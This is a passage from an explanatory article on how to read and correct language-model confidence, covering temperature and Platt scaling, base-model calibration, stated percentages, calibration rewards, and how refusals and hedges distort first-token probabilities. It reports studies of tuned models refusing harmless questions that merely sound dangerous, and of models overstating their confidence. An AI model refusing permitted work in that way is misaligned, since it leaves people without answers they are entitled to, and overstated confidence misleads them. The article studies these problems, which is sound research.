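A second model also gets 70 right, but gives 99.99% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 99.9% to the other 50, of which 25 are right. The two readings are almost identical, but they should be 90% and 50%. No temperature can correct both. A temperature of 4.2 lowers the first to 90% but the second only to 84%. Platt scaling, applied to the confidence in the favoured answer, can correct both, with *a* = 0.954 and *b* = −6.59. So when temperature scaling fails, a model's confidence may still distinguish its more reliable answers from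 its less reliable ones.

The ECE alone is a poor guide to which case applies. If a polarised model gives nearly 100% to every favoured answer and is right 95% of the time, its ECE is only 0.05, even though the readings don't show which 5% of the answers are wrong. The paper recommends checking that readings still separate right answers from wrong ones before using them to decide when to trust a model.

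The paper reports no attempt to refit the temperature, so it is less certain how many recent models can't be corrected. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did refit the temperature in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. In their tests, most of the readings from the tuned Qwen2.5 14B were close to 100%, which looks much like polarisation, and the ECE was 0.167. A temperature fitted on known answers lowered the ECE to 0.023.

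As the first imaginary model shows, a low ECE after refitting does not prove that the readings are informative. But some information often seems to survive further training, as Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) reported in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*. It is therefore worth calculating a model's AUROC before abandoning its probabilities. A correction can help if the AUROC is well above 0.5, but repeated sampling is a better choice if it is close to 0.5. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found that agreement among ten sampled answers remained well calibrated in models whose token probabilities had collapsed, although a model that keeps making the same mistake will still look confident.

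An AUROC clearly below 0.5, like the one Li and colleagues found before reasoning, is a different problem, because the readings contain information but rank the answers in reverse. Temperature scaling keeps the wrong order, whereas Platt scaling with a negative *a* would reverse it. Relying on that correction for kinds of question not used to fit it would be risky, because there is no obvious reason for the reversal to hold there.

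### Using the base model as a reference

Known answers are sometimes hard to get, for instance when each one requires a specialist's time. If the base version of a tuned model is available, its better-calibrated probabilities can be used instead.

DACA, a method that Luo and colleagues describe as a starting point for their own, gives the base model and the tuned model the same questions, without the correct answers. It keeps the questions on which both models favour the same option and finds the single temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. Once that temperature is found, the base model is no longer needed.

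Leaving out questions on which the two models disagree prevents the correction from going too far. If the base model gives "True" 60% but the tuned model gives "False" 95%, no temperature can make the tuned model favour "True". The closest match is an infinite temperature, which would turn every reading into 50%. A few such questions would push the fitted temperature too high for all the others. The tuned model may also disagree because it learned something new, in which case the base model's confidence is the wrong target.

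Luo and colleagues wanted to use the disagreements as well. Language models compute their answer in a series of steps called layers, and one can read a provisional answer from each. When a base and a tuned Llama model ended up agreeing, their provisional answers stayed similar throughout, and the tuned model was just more confident at the end. When they ended up disagreeing, their provisional answers diverged abruptly at a middle layer.

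Dual-Align finds the layer where the tuned model splits from its base model, then measures how evenly the support for the chosen answer is spread over the remaining layers. In the tuned models, very high confidence tended to go with support concentrated in a few layers, which was not the case in the base models. Dual-Align chooses a temperature that brings this measure closer to the base model's on questions where the two models diverge, and matches the final probabilities to the base model's on the other questions.

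For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, DACA lowered the ECE from 0.108 to 0.078, and Dual-Align lowered it to 0.029. An ordinary temperature fitted on known answers reached 0.015. For Qwen2.5 14B, Dual-Align reached 0.024, close to the 0.023 obtained with known answers. For Gemma 3 27B, Dual-Align lowered the ECE from 0.238 to 0.052. So the base model is a good substitute for known answers, but there is little reason to use it when known answers are available.

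The method also requires a base model that can answer in the format the prompt asks for. The study of polarisation had to leave out the base version of Gemma 3 27B because none of the answer letters appeared among its 20 most likely tokens. One can still compare the letters' logits with each other, as Luo and colleagues do, but the base model's confidence is then a ratio between the probabilities of answers it was very unlikely to write. Companies that sell access to their models rarely offer the matching base model, so this correction mainly suits open models.

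### Asking for a percentage

One can also ask the model to write down how confident it is, instead of reading the probability of a token. This method is called verbalised confidence, and an example prompt is "State whether the claim is true, then give the probability from 0% to 100% that your answer is correct." The percentage is ordinary text, so the method works with any model, including those that don't return log-probabilities.

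Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that GPT-3 could learn to state its confidence in its answers. They trained it on arithmetic questions, each paired with an answer and a confidence level based on GPT-3's own success rate for that type of question. If it got 30% of a certain type of sum right, the training examples of that type gave a confidence of 30%. The trained model's stated confidence was well calibrated, and it remained moderately so on kinds of arithmetic that were not in the training. Arithmetic suits this method because one can easily generate any number of similar questions and measure the success rate on each type.

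A year later, tuned models could state percentages without special training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the percentages that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated with the probabilities the models gave to their answers. On trivia, school science and common misconceptions, the stated percentages were usually better calibrated, often with about half the ECE. One possible reason is that tuning sharpened the models' choice of answer more than it changed how they write about certainty.

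This advantage has not held up in general. Luo and colleagues included stated confidence, which they call "Elicitation", among the methods they compared. The table shows the ECE before any correction.

| Tuned model | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.184 |

Stated confidence did better on two of the three models and worse on the third, but its errors were large on all three. A temperature fitted on known answers did far better on the two models in the table for which temperature results are given above.

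*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* reports worse results for both methods. It asked models to assess their own long answers to science and mathematics questions. The instruction-tuned models gave only a handful of different percentages, mostly high ones, which did not correlate with accuracy. P(True) did no better, because many models gave nearly 100% to right and wrong answers alike. Some reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss on the hardest science questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used short factual questions and different models, so their 2023 finding does not contradict these results, but it may not hold for newer models or harder tasks.

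Even a model trained to state its confidence can give unstable figures. Yu and colleagues examined a Llama model that had been rewarded for calibrated percentages. After the same answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several different percentages, and rewordings of that answer came with different percentages. Averaging over several replies reduces this instability. If half the replies give 90%, three in ten give 80% and the rest give 60%, the average is 81%. Averaging does not correct a general tendency to overstate confidence.

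One can correct that tendency by testing the model on statements whose answers are known. Since models use so few percentages, a lookup table is often enough. If a model states 95% for 90 test statements and 63 of its answers are right, the table changes 95% to 70%. As with temperature, this only helps if the model's answers are right more often when it states a higher percentage.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

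A developer can also change the reward, for example by asking for a percentage with each answer and subtracting its Brier score from the reward. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of some kind. Stating 99% each time lowers its reward by 0.294 per question on average, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.21, the smallest possible reduction. This reward therefore favors reporting the 30% chance of error, unlike a reward for right answers alone.

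Yu and colleagues compared their method, CSR, with Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, which both reward a model for stating confidence percentages that agree with the facts. CSR samples several answers to each question, without asking for percentages. It rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. After this training, agreement among the answers should be a sign that they are right.

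The calibration part of this reward is not enough on its own, because a model whose answers are nearly all wrong can maximize it by making them all different, without getting any right. CSR therefore adds the calibration part to the usual reward for right answers and increases its weight as training proceeds.

The researchers trained every model on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and three other question collections. The table gives the averages over all four collections, with the ECE first and the AUROC second.

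| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.173 / 0.75 | 0.259 / 0.79 | 0.201 / 0.74 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 / 0.78 | 0.122 / 0.76 | 0.133 / 0.80 |
| RLCR | 0.163 / 0.70 | 0.199 / 0.70 | 0.184 / 0.68 |
| CSR | 0.108 / 0.83 | 0.111 / 0.87 | 0.130 / 0.80 |

RLCR, which rewards stated confidence, lowered the ECE in five of six cases but also lowered the AUROC in four. The percentages became more accurate on average but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. CSR improved both measures in all three families.

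The comparison has two weaknesses. The figures for Rewarding Doubt and RLCR come from stated percentages, while the others come from agreement among samples, so the table compares ways of measuring confidence as well as ways of training. Training can also improve calibration while making answers less accurate. Under Rewarding Doubt, the Mistral model's average accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, although its stated confidence matched its accuracy better than before. CSR left accuracy roughly unchanged or slightly higher.

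None of this directly tests the probability of "True" after such training. A developer could apply a proper scoring rule to that probability in the same way, but would still have to check the result on subjects the training questions didn't cover.

### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on what the model's provider makes available.

| Access | Correction | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
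| Replies only, as with GPT-6 Astra | Ask for a percentage and correct it with a lookup table from known answers | If accuracy doesn't rise with the stated percentage, use repeated sampling |
| Probabilities of both answers, and known answers | Refit the temperature, or use Platt scaling if the model leans towards "True" | An AUROC near 0.5 means that no rescaling will help |
| Weights of the tuned and base models, but no known answers | Match the tuned model's confidence to the base model's | The base model must give the answer tokens a reasonable share of the probability |
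| Weights, and the means to train the model | Add calibration to the training objective | Accuracy may fall, and calibration may not carry over to new subjects |

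## When a tuned model refuses or hedges instead of answering

The corrections in the previous section adjust the probabilities of "True" and "False", but a tuned model's most likely first word is sometimes neither. Developers train models to begin some replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 100%, so if "I" has a 90% probability, "True", "False" and all other tokens share the remaining 10%.

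*SDialog* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for building and testing chatbots, reports first-token probabilities for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a tuned model from Meta. The average probability that a reply began with "I" was 0.95 over a set of harmful requests. On harmless requests, the model spread its probability more evenly across possible first tokens. The paper therefore treats "I" as a sign of refusal. This is reasonable for harmful requests but risky for true-or-false questions, where "I" could also begin an answer such as "I think that's true".

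Refusals begin with similar words because the refusals in the training examples do. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most replies in a published collection of safety-training examples open with a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explain why. Training on these replies repeatedly strengthens the same few openings, whereas answers to different questions begin with different words.

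### Refusal, abstention and hedge

A model can fail to say "True" or "False" for different reasons, and the first token often doesn't reveal which one applies.

| | Example question | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: a rule forbids an answer | True or false: people should vote for the Green Party. | "I can't take sides in an election." |
| Abstention: the model lacks the knowledge | True or false: the number of polar bears alive today is even. | "I don't know." |
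| Hedge: the reply doesn't commit to an answer | True or false: coffee is good for you. | "It depends on how much you drink." |

The refusal and the abstention in the table both start with "I", so someone has to read the whole reply to tell them apart. Researchers also differ on what counts as abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count any reply that avoids a direct answer, including one that only adds caveats, but they exclude questions that a model declines for reasons of policy or safety.

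Some replies combine refusal language with an answer, such as "I don't have personal opinions, but most scientists agree that it's true." *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that the accompanying image can't answer, gives each reply one main label, either an attempted answer or a particular kind of refusal. It adds a separate mark if the reply contains both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. The same scheme would suit true-or-false questions.

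Developers may also want a model to hedge. If a model is 80% confident in a statement, replying "Probably" every time is more useful to most people than replying "True" 80% of the time and "False" 20% of the time. But the probability of "Probably" as the first token might then be 99%, which is the model's confidence in a choice of words, and the first-token probabilities no longer show its 80% confidence in the statement.

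### "Are bugs real?"

In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that text-davinci-002, the default GPT-3 model at the time, repeatedly gave nearly the same reply to "Are bugs real?", even at temperature 1. The reply was that there is no one definitive answer, and the model gave many of the tokens in it a probability above 99%. The original base model, davinci, gave more varied replies.

A reader of the post then looked up the probabilities of the opening words.

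| Opening | Probability | Usual continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 38.46% | "Yes, bugs are real" |
| "There" | 35.53% | "There is no simple answer to this question", then two meanings of the question, with a yes to both |
| "B" | 12% | "Bugs are real" |

At temperature 1, about half the replies simply said that bugs are real, and about a third hedged. Another reader repeated the check and said that, after reading the post, they had expected closer to 90% of replies to hedge.

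At temperature 0, the software would always print "Yes", because 38% is more than 36%, and the hedge would disappear. A small change could reverse such a narrow lead. For a slightly different version of the question, the post shows a temperature-0 reply that begins "There is no one answer". Even at a temperature as low as 0.2, "There" would still open about 40% of the replies, by the formula from the section on temperature.

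The table omits the first token, which was two line breaks in 99.9% of the model's replies, and gives the probabilities of the token that came next. The first token alone gives no information about the model's answer on bugs, and "B" means little without its continuation, "Bugs are real".

The model's confidence is still fairly easy to read here despite the hedging. "Yes" and "B" together have 50.5% of the probability. Even if the 14% missing from the table all belonged to "No", the confidence that bugs are real would be 78%. The hedged answer is yes in both senses of the question, so it isn't evidence of much doubt.

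The share of straightforward answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. "Please answer clearly and concisely: are bugs real?" raised it above 95%, while asking the model to answer "frankly" raised it only from 50% to 55%. A request for brevity gives the model no new information about insects, so the original 36% for "There" seems to have mostly reflected the style of the reply.

A tuned model hedged when asked the silly question "Are bugs real?", but this case can't show that safety training was the cause, because there was no version of the model tuned in the same way without safety examples. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes an initial suspicion that the tuning examples included controversial questions with answers meant to offend nobody, and that the question about bugs looked similar enough to trigger the same kind of reply. But the model was just as repetitive in a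 very different task, a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, where the narrator kept walking out. OpenAI also hadn't used RLHF on this model, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains.

Raising the temperature did not help much either. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense. The hedge was so much more probable than the sensible alternatives that unsuitable words gained probability before those alternatives became likely. The author also edited the reply partway through, for instance by inserting a claim that people who believe in bugs are naive, but the model often ended with the same sentence, that it is up to the individual to decide. The later tokens of a reply that has begun to hedge are therefore a poor source of a verdict.

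### Dividing by almost nothing

The bug question left at least half the probability on answers. Suppose instead that a tuned model gives "True" 2%, "False" 1% and various refusal openings 90%. Dividing by the answer mass, as in the formula for confidence, gives

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.01} = 67\%$$

This looks like an ordinary reading, but it rests on 3% of the probability.

There is a reasonable argument for trusting the 67% figure. The ratio between two token probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If tuning raised the logits of the refusal openings but did not change those of "True" and "False", that difference is the same as before, and the model would have given exactly 67% without being trained to refuse.

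Tuning a model to refuse can change the gap between its "True" and "False" logits. Suppose a model gives "True" 69.3%, "False" 29.7% and "I" 1%, so that its reading, the share of "True" among the two answers, is 70%, and we train it on an example in which the reply begins with "I". If training could adjust these three logits directly, each step would raise the logit of "I" and lower the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so "True" would fall faster than "False". By the time "I" reached 90%, "True" would be at 5.2% and "False" at 4.8%. The reading would have dropped from 70% to 52%, although the example contained no information about the statement. In a real model the logits depend on millions of shared weights, so the effect could be smaller or larger, but training on refusals does not reward the model for keeping the ratio of "True" to "False" accurate.

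When "True" and "False" both have small probabilities, replies that begin with one of those words but don't answer the question can also distort the reading. The 2% for "True" might include replies such as "True neutrality is difficult on this subject". If those account for half of it, the reading falls from 67% to 50%. With "True" at 60% and "False" at 30%, losing the same percentage point would lower the reading only from 67% to 66%.

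A test with dice is another reason for caution. Someone asked text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained successor to text-davinci-002, to report the roll of a six-sided die. It gave almost no probability to the numbers 1 to 6 and a lot to placeholders such as "X" and a row of underscores. Both davinci and text-davinci-002 gave the numbers much more probability, though text-davinci-002 put over 73% on the 6. The tester said one could force text-davinci-003 to print a number, but doubted that the ratios between such unlikely tokens meant anything. The tester didn't report those ratios, so we don't know how far the six probabilities were from equal.

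When the answer mass is tiny, it is best to report it alone and give no reading. In the invented case, the report would be "answer mass 3%, no reading". The test set of statements with known answers can help to set the minimum answer mass for giving a reading. One can sort the statements by answer mass and check calibration and AUROC separately for those with little of it. If the readings are as good there as elsewhere, the minimum can be lower. One should fix the minimum before looking at new statements, because otherwise it is easy to adjust it to keep the readings one likes.

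Measuring the total probability of refusals also helps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this by multiplying the token probabilities within each of a set of typical openings, such as "I am an AI language model", and adding the results. The paper's list would need changes for true-or-false questions because it includes "No," and "It is not accurate", which would be verdicts here. It also contains both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request". Every reply that begins with the longer phrase also begins with the shorter one, so adding their probabilities would count some refusals twice.

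### When the token and the written answer disagree

If the answer mass is low, the answer token with the highest probability may not match what the model then writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in six tuned models, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. They asked each model 414 survey questions about public issues, with lettered options that included "Refused". They repeated each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

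For the first-token method, the researchers took the option letter with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. They then let the model write its whole reply at temperature 0 and used a classifier to identify which option it gave. To build the classifier, they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained another language model on most of them. Its labels matched the human labels for 99% of the replies not used in its training.

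The letter and the reply often did not match. In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate ranged from 66.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, and it was generally lower for Mistral's models. Some models opened with "Sure!" before giving an option, and others declined to express a view. The smallest Llama 2 model refused most often, at 51.4%, while the largest refused less than 10% of the time. Refusals explained a good part of the mismatches but left many unexplained.

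The first-token method compares only the letters with each other, so it produces an answer even when the model is about to write "I don't have personal opinions", a weakness it shares with the 67% reading above. The mismatch rates combine cases where the letters had 3% of the probability with cases where they had 90%, so they don't show how much of the problem would be removed by requiring the letters to have a minimum total probability.

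Mismatches also occurred on factual questions. The table shows the results on MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier, when the prompt asked for a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
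| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The written answers were more accurate overall for every model, though by less than one percentage point for Mistral's. They did far worse on moral scenarios for the smallest Llama 2 model, which refused every question and so got none right in writing, while the first-token method still gave it a score. Counting the refusals makes sense when measuring what users will see. The first-token score might show what the model would have answered, but only if the ratios are still sound when the model refuses.

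Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models. Giving a sample question ending in "Answer: C" instead worked poorly. With the sample, C was the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction, while its written answers were more evenly spread. Wang and colleagues also found that higher temperatures reduced mismatches and refusals but made answers less consistent.

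These models are from 2023, and larger ones did better, so newer models may have fewer mismatches. Either way, it is easy to check a model by having it write full replies to about a hundred of the test statements and counting how often the verdict matches the favoured token.

### Giving refusal its own probability

A developer who trains a model can avoid some of this by separating the decision to answer from the answer. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) added two special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, a base model, and tuned it with one token before every refusal and the other before every ordinary answer. The tuned model begins each reply with one of the two tokens, and the probability of the refusal token estimates how likely it is that the model should decline.

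The software can compare that probability with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the model declines whenever the refusal token's probability is above 10%, and with a threshold of 0.9, it declines only when that probability is above 90%. In the paper's illustration, someone asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. At a low threshold, the model corrects the mistake and names H. G. Wells, which the researchers count as a refusal because the reply rejects the question. At a high threshold, it answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1952. Changing the threshold requires no further training, while the usual alternative requires training several models on different amounts of refusal data.

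The researchers tested this on 1,000 questions that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were appropriate with the share of the first 1,000 questions that it refused. Adding the tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 even without a threshold, and the rate of wrongly refused questions fell from 18.2% to 13.3%.

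A model can also have several refusal tokens, one for each reason to refuse. In another version, the researchers used five, including one for safety and one for questions with no determinate answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for only two of the categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and left wrongful refusals at about 12%. With one token for all refusals, a threshold of 0.1 raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%. Separate tokens would be useful for true-or-false questions, where it matters whether the model refused because of a rule or because it lacked the knowledge to answer.

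The tokens don't fully determine the reply. After the refusal token, the model declined 1,019 times and answered 29 times. After the answer token, it answered 277 times and declined 46 times, about one time in seven. Many of the 29 answers began with a disclaimer. When asked for its opinion on climate change, for example, the model wrote that it had no opinions and then described the scientific consensus.

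The refusal probability isn't well calibrated by itself either. Its expected calibration error was 0.12 measured against how often the refusal token appeared, and 0.27 measured against how often the model declined to answer. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowered these to 0.11 and 0.23. If the threshold is set at 0.3, one therefore shouldn't expect three in ten of the questions at that level to need a refusal.

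With such a model, one could read the probability of declining separately from the confidence in "True" once the answer token is in place. Refusal openings would then take less of the probability in the second step. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't remove the objection to tiny ratios. If every training example on a subject is a refusal, tuning hasn't taught the model how to divide its probability between "True" and "False" on that subject, whichever token comes first.

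### Does safety tuning suppress answers?

People who see these refusals often conclude that safety tuning hides answers the base model would have given. Testing this would require a base model and at least two tuned versions of it, trained identically except that one training set included safety examples. All the models would judge the same statements in the same format. For each statement, the researchers would record the answer mass, the reading, the written reply and the reason for any refusal. The statements would need to include plain facts as well as sensitive, contested and unanswerable ones, because a model may treat each group differently.

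The second version matters because any tuning changes how a model replies. If the only comparison is between a base model and a finished chatbot, ordinary instruction training could have caused the whole difference.

Jain and colleagues used nearly this design with their refusal examples. The table compares three versions of Llama 3 8B, all trained without the special tokens. UltraChat is a collection of ordinary chat conversations.

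| Training examples | Unsafe requests refused | Acceptable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat only | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| UltraChat and about 10,000 refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| The same, plus about 1,000 borderline questions with answers | 99.2% | 18.2% |

Training on refusals strongly suppressed answers to acceptable questions. The questions in the last column deliberately resemble ones the model should refuse, so the refusal rate for everyday questions would be lower. The refusals covered more than safety, including incomplete questions and requests the model could not carry out.

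Refusals can also spread to unrelated subjects. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events that were too recent or had no clear date. When the training data included no similar questions that the model should answer, its refusal rate on ordinary trivia rose from about 0% to about 15%. Adding one such example for every refusal prevented the rise.

Kim and Kim investigated which part of a refusal in the training data makes a model refuse harmless questions. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 unsafe requests, changing only how the replies to the unsafe requests were written, and then tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous. When the training replies to unsafe requests began with a stock refusal, the Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The table shows how often it answered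 such questions in one test set and how often it complied with harmful requests in another.

| Training replies to unsafe requests | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal first, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Reasons first, stock refusal last | 60% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |
| Reasons only, naming the specific danger | 80% | 4% |

This fits the competing-tokens explanation. When every safety example opens with the same few words, the model can learn to produce them whenever a question contains words like "shoot" or "blow up". An explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal has to begin differently from an explanation of why poisoning someone is dangerous, so training doesn't raise the probability of any single opening as much. However, compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 5% or 6% in the versions with reasons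 only.

Tuning has had more mixed effects in studies of unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues collected over 35,000 of these questions from 20 sources, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They compared a Llama 3.1 base model with versions saved after successive stages of tuning. Tuning generally made the model better at answering correctly and at recognising unanswerable questions, but it didn't help when the question lacked essential details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, made the model worse at abstaining.

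Further training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with their ordinary tuned versions. The reasoning-trained versions often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may be due to judging errors.

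Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums with two wrong answers to choose from. A good reply would point out that neither was right or give the correct sum. When the prompt didn't warn that the options might be wrong, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B gave a good reply 99% of the time, and the version tuned on human preferences did so 16% of the time. Tuning made this model less likely to object and more likely to choose an answer. This didn't happen with every model. DeepSeekMath scored 92% as a base model, 12% after instruction training and 100% after RLHF.

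Two studies show that training a model to abstain can leave it too confident or make it refuse too often. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) used questions about facts that change over time, and found that supervised training turned models from too cautious to too confident. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained only by imitating good replies was the best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also refused answerable questions most often and got fewer of them right. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance.

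So the claim is right about harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Training on stock refusals makes models withhold answers to them. For contested opinions, Wang and colleagues found many refusals but had no base models for comparison. For unanswerable questions, the more common complaint is that tuned models answer too readily. These studies mainly judged written replies, so they don't show whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" stay informative when the written reply is a refusal.

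### What declining gains and costs

Sometimes declining is the only good reply. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog, and who states the prescription of 5 mg per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Any definite dose would be a guess. A true-or-false question can also leave out necessary information, and a reading of 60% for "The dog needs 50 mg" would look more informative than it is.

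*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of one for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and zero for a wrong answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts that are often obscure, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got about 18 right and 27 wrong. The original model rarely declined, and it got about 22 right and 78 wrong out of every 100 questions it attempted. The training removed many wrong answers but also a few correct ones.

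Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models decline too little because of how people score them. Most of the influential tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns none, so a model that aims for a high score should never decline. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and names several of these tests, including two multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option.

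The argument explains an incentive, but it doesn't prove that test scores caused any particular model's overconfidence. That depends on how the developer used the scores in training. The argument does suggest giving partial credit for declining to answer as a remedy. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" *r*, answering gives a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried rewards of this kind and found that moderate ones could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

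On true-or-false questions, a well-calibrated model's favoured answer is right at least half the time, so declining to answer for a reward of *r* = 0.3 would never be worthwhile. With *r* = 0.8, the model should answer "True" when its confidence is above 80%, "False" when it is below 20%, and "I don't know" in between.

Such a model would be safer for someone who reads only the printed word, since its "True" and "False" answers would be right at least 80% of the time. But the same training destroys information about the model's confidence. Statements it rated 25% and 75% likely to be true would both produce "I don't know" with a probability near 100%, and any remaining difference between them would appear only in the tiny probabilities of "True" and "False".

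## Whether the probability shows what the model believes

When a base model gives "false" a probability of 86%, it is predicting how a text continues. A person who is 86% sure that a passage about polar bears is false has a degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence, about the bears themselves. In their work on stated confidence, Lin, Hilton and Evans illustrate the difference with someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work and is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not the word "vaccine".

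### From a word to a claim

The probability of the word can stand in for confidence in the claim only if people who write verdicts on such statements mostly get them right and the model can tell true statements from false ones.

Suppose that writers label a share *a* of statements correctly, and that on the model's information a passage has a probability *c* of being false. The best prediction for the next word is then

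$$P(\text{"false"}) = a\,c + (1-a)(1-c)$$

If writers are right 90% of the time, a reading of 86% for "false" corresponds to a *c* of 95%, and even a *c* of 100% would give a reading of only 90%. If the model assigns equal probability to the passage being true or false, *c* is 50% and so is the reading, however reliable the writers are. As described earlier, this relationship doesn't hold for popular myths, because most writers' verdicts on them are wrong.

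### The dispute under the polar-bear post

*Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves* argues that GPT-3's weights, the numbers set in training, contain "something very much like beliefs". GPT-3 will write that polar bears eat coconuts if the text leads that way, but it then tends to call the claim false. It tends both to write other statements and to call them true. The blogger noticed a similar pattern while writing the prompt, when the second and third silly sentences followed from the mood of the first and expressed no belief. The blogger concedes that people also check their beliefs against each other and have direct experience of the world, which GPT-3 lacks.

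A commenter, entirelyuseless, replied that this argument works only if GPT-3 knows what "false" means, and that it can't know this without experience connecting words to the world. On this view, "false" is just the more likely comment on such a passage. It is usually correct too, but only because people who write comments try to say true things.

Both accept that GPT-3 is predicting text, so part of the disagreement is about the word "belief". *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too much to their users, uses the definition from behavioural economics, where a belief is a probability estimate about the world. It measures the estimates a model gives and makes no claim about the model's internal workings. The commenter used "belief" in a more demanding sense. Keeling and Street (2024) also use a more demanding sense in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, where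 they treat credences as mental states. They find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the usual experiments might give wrong answers even if the credences exist.

Experiments can still test the simplest version of the commenter's view. If a model only repeats the usual comment, it should do badly on statements that nobody has commented on. It should also repeat popular errors and change its verdict when the implied speaker changes.

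### Statements nobody has commented on

Good calibration on trivia is weak evidence that the probability shows what the model believes, because people have written about most of the subjects. A model could also be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, as Lin, Hilton and Evans point out. They used arithmetic to rule this out, because GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so human doubts would have predicted its mistakes poorly. After further training, its stated confidence became well calibrated. This shows that a model can learn to report its reliability, but not that the probability of "True" already reflects it.

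Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested verdicts on new statements by giving Qwen3 models a list of premises and asking whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change, such as a negation. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gap between the logits of "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.98. The models could not have done this just by recalling familiar comments, because the answer depended on the premises supplied.

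Part of the success may have come from how plausible the conclusions sounded. The researchers checked this in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right verdict from a model's internal activity. The probe's AUROC was 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them. But when the invalid conclusions used the same words as valid ones with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

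The same small model did little better than chance (its logits gave an AUROC of 0.54) when it had to verify where an ant ended up after four to six moves on a grid. The wrong positions looked exactly as plausible as the right ones. So the models can sometimes work out whether a new statement is true. The commenter could reply that this is just a more elaborate way of predicting comments, and the experiment can't refute that.

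### Misconceptions and implied speakers

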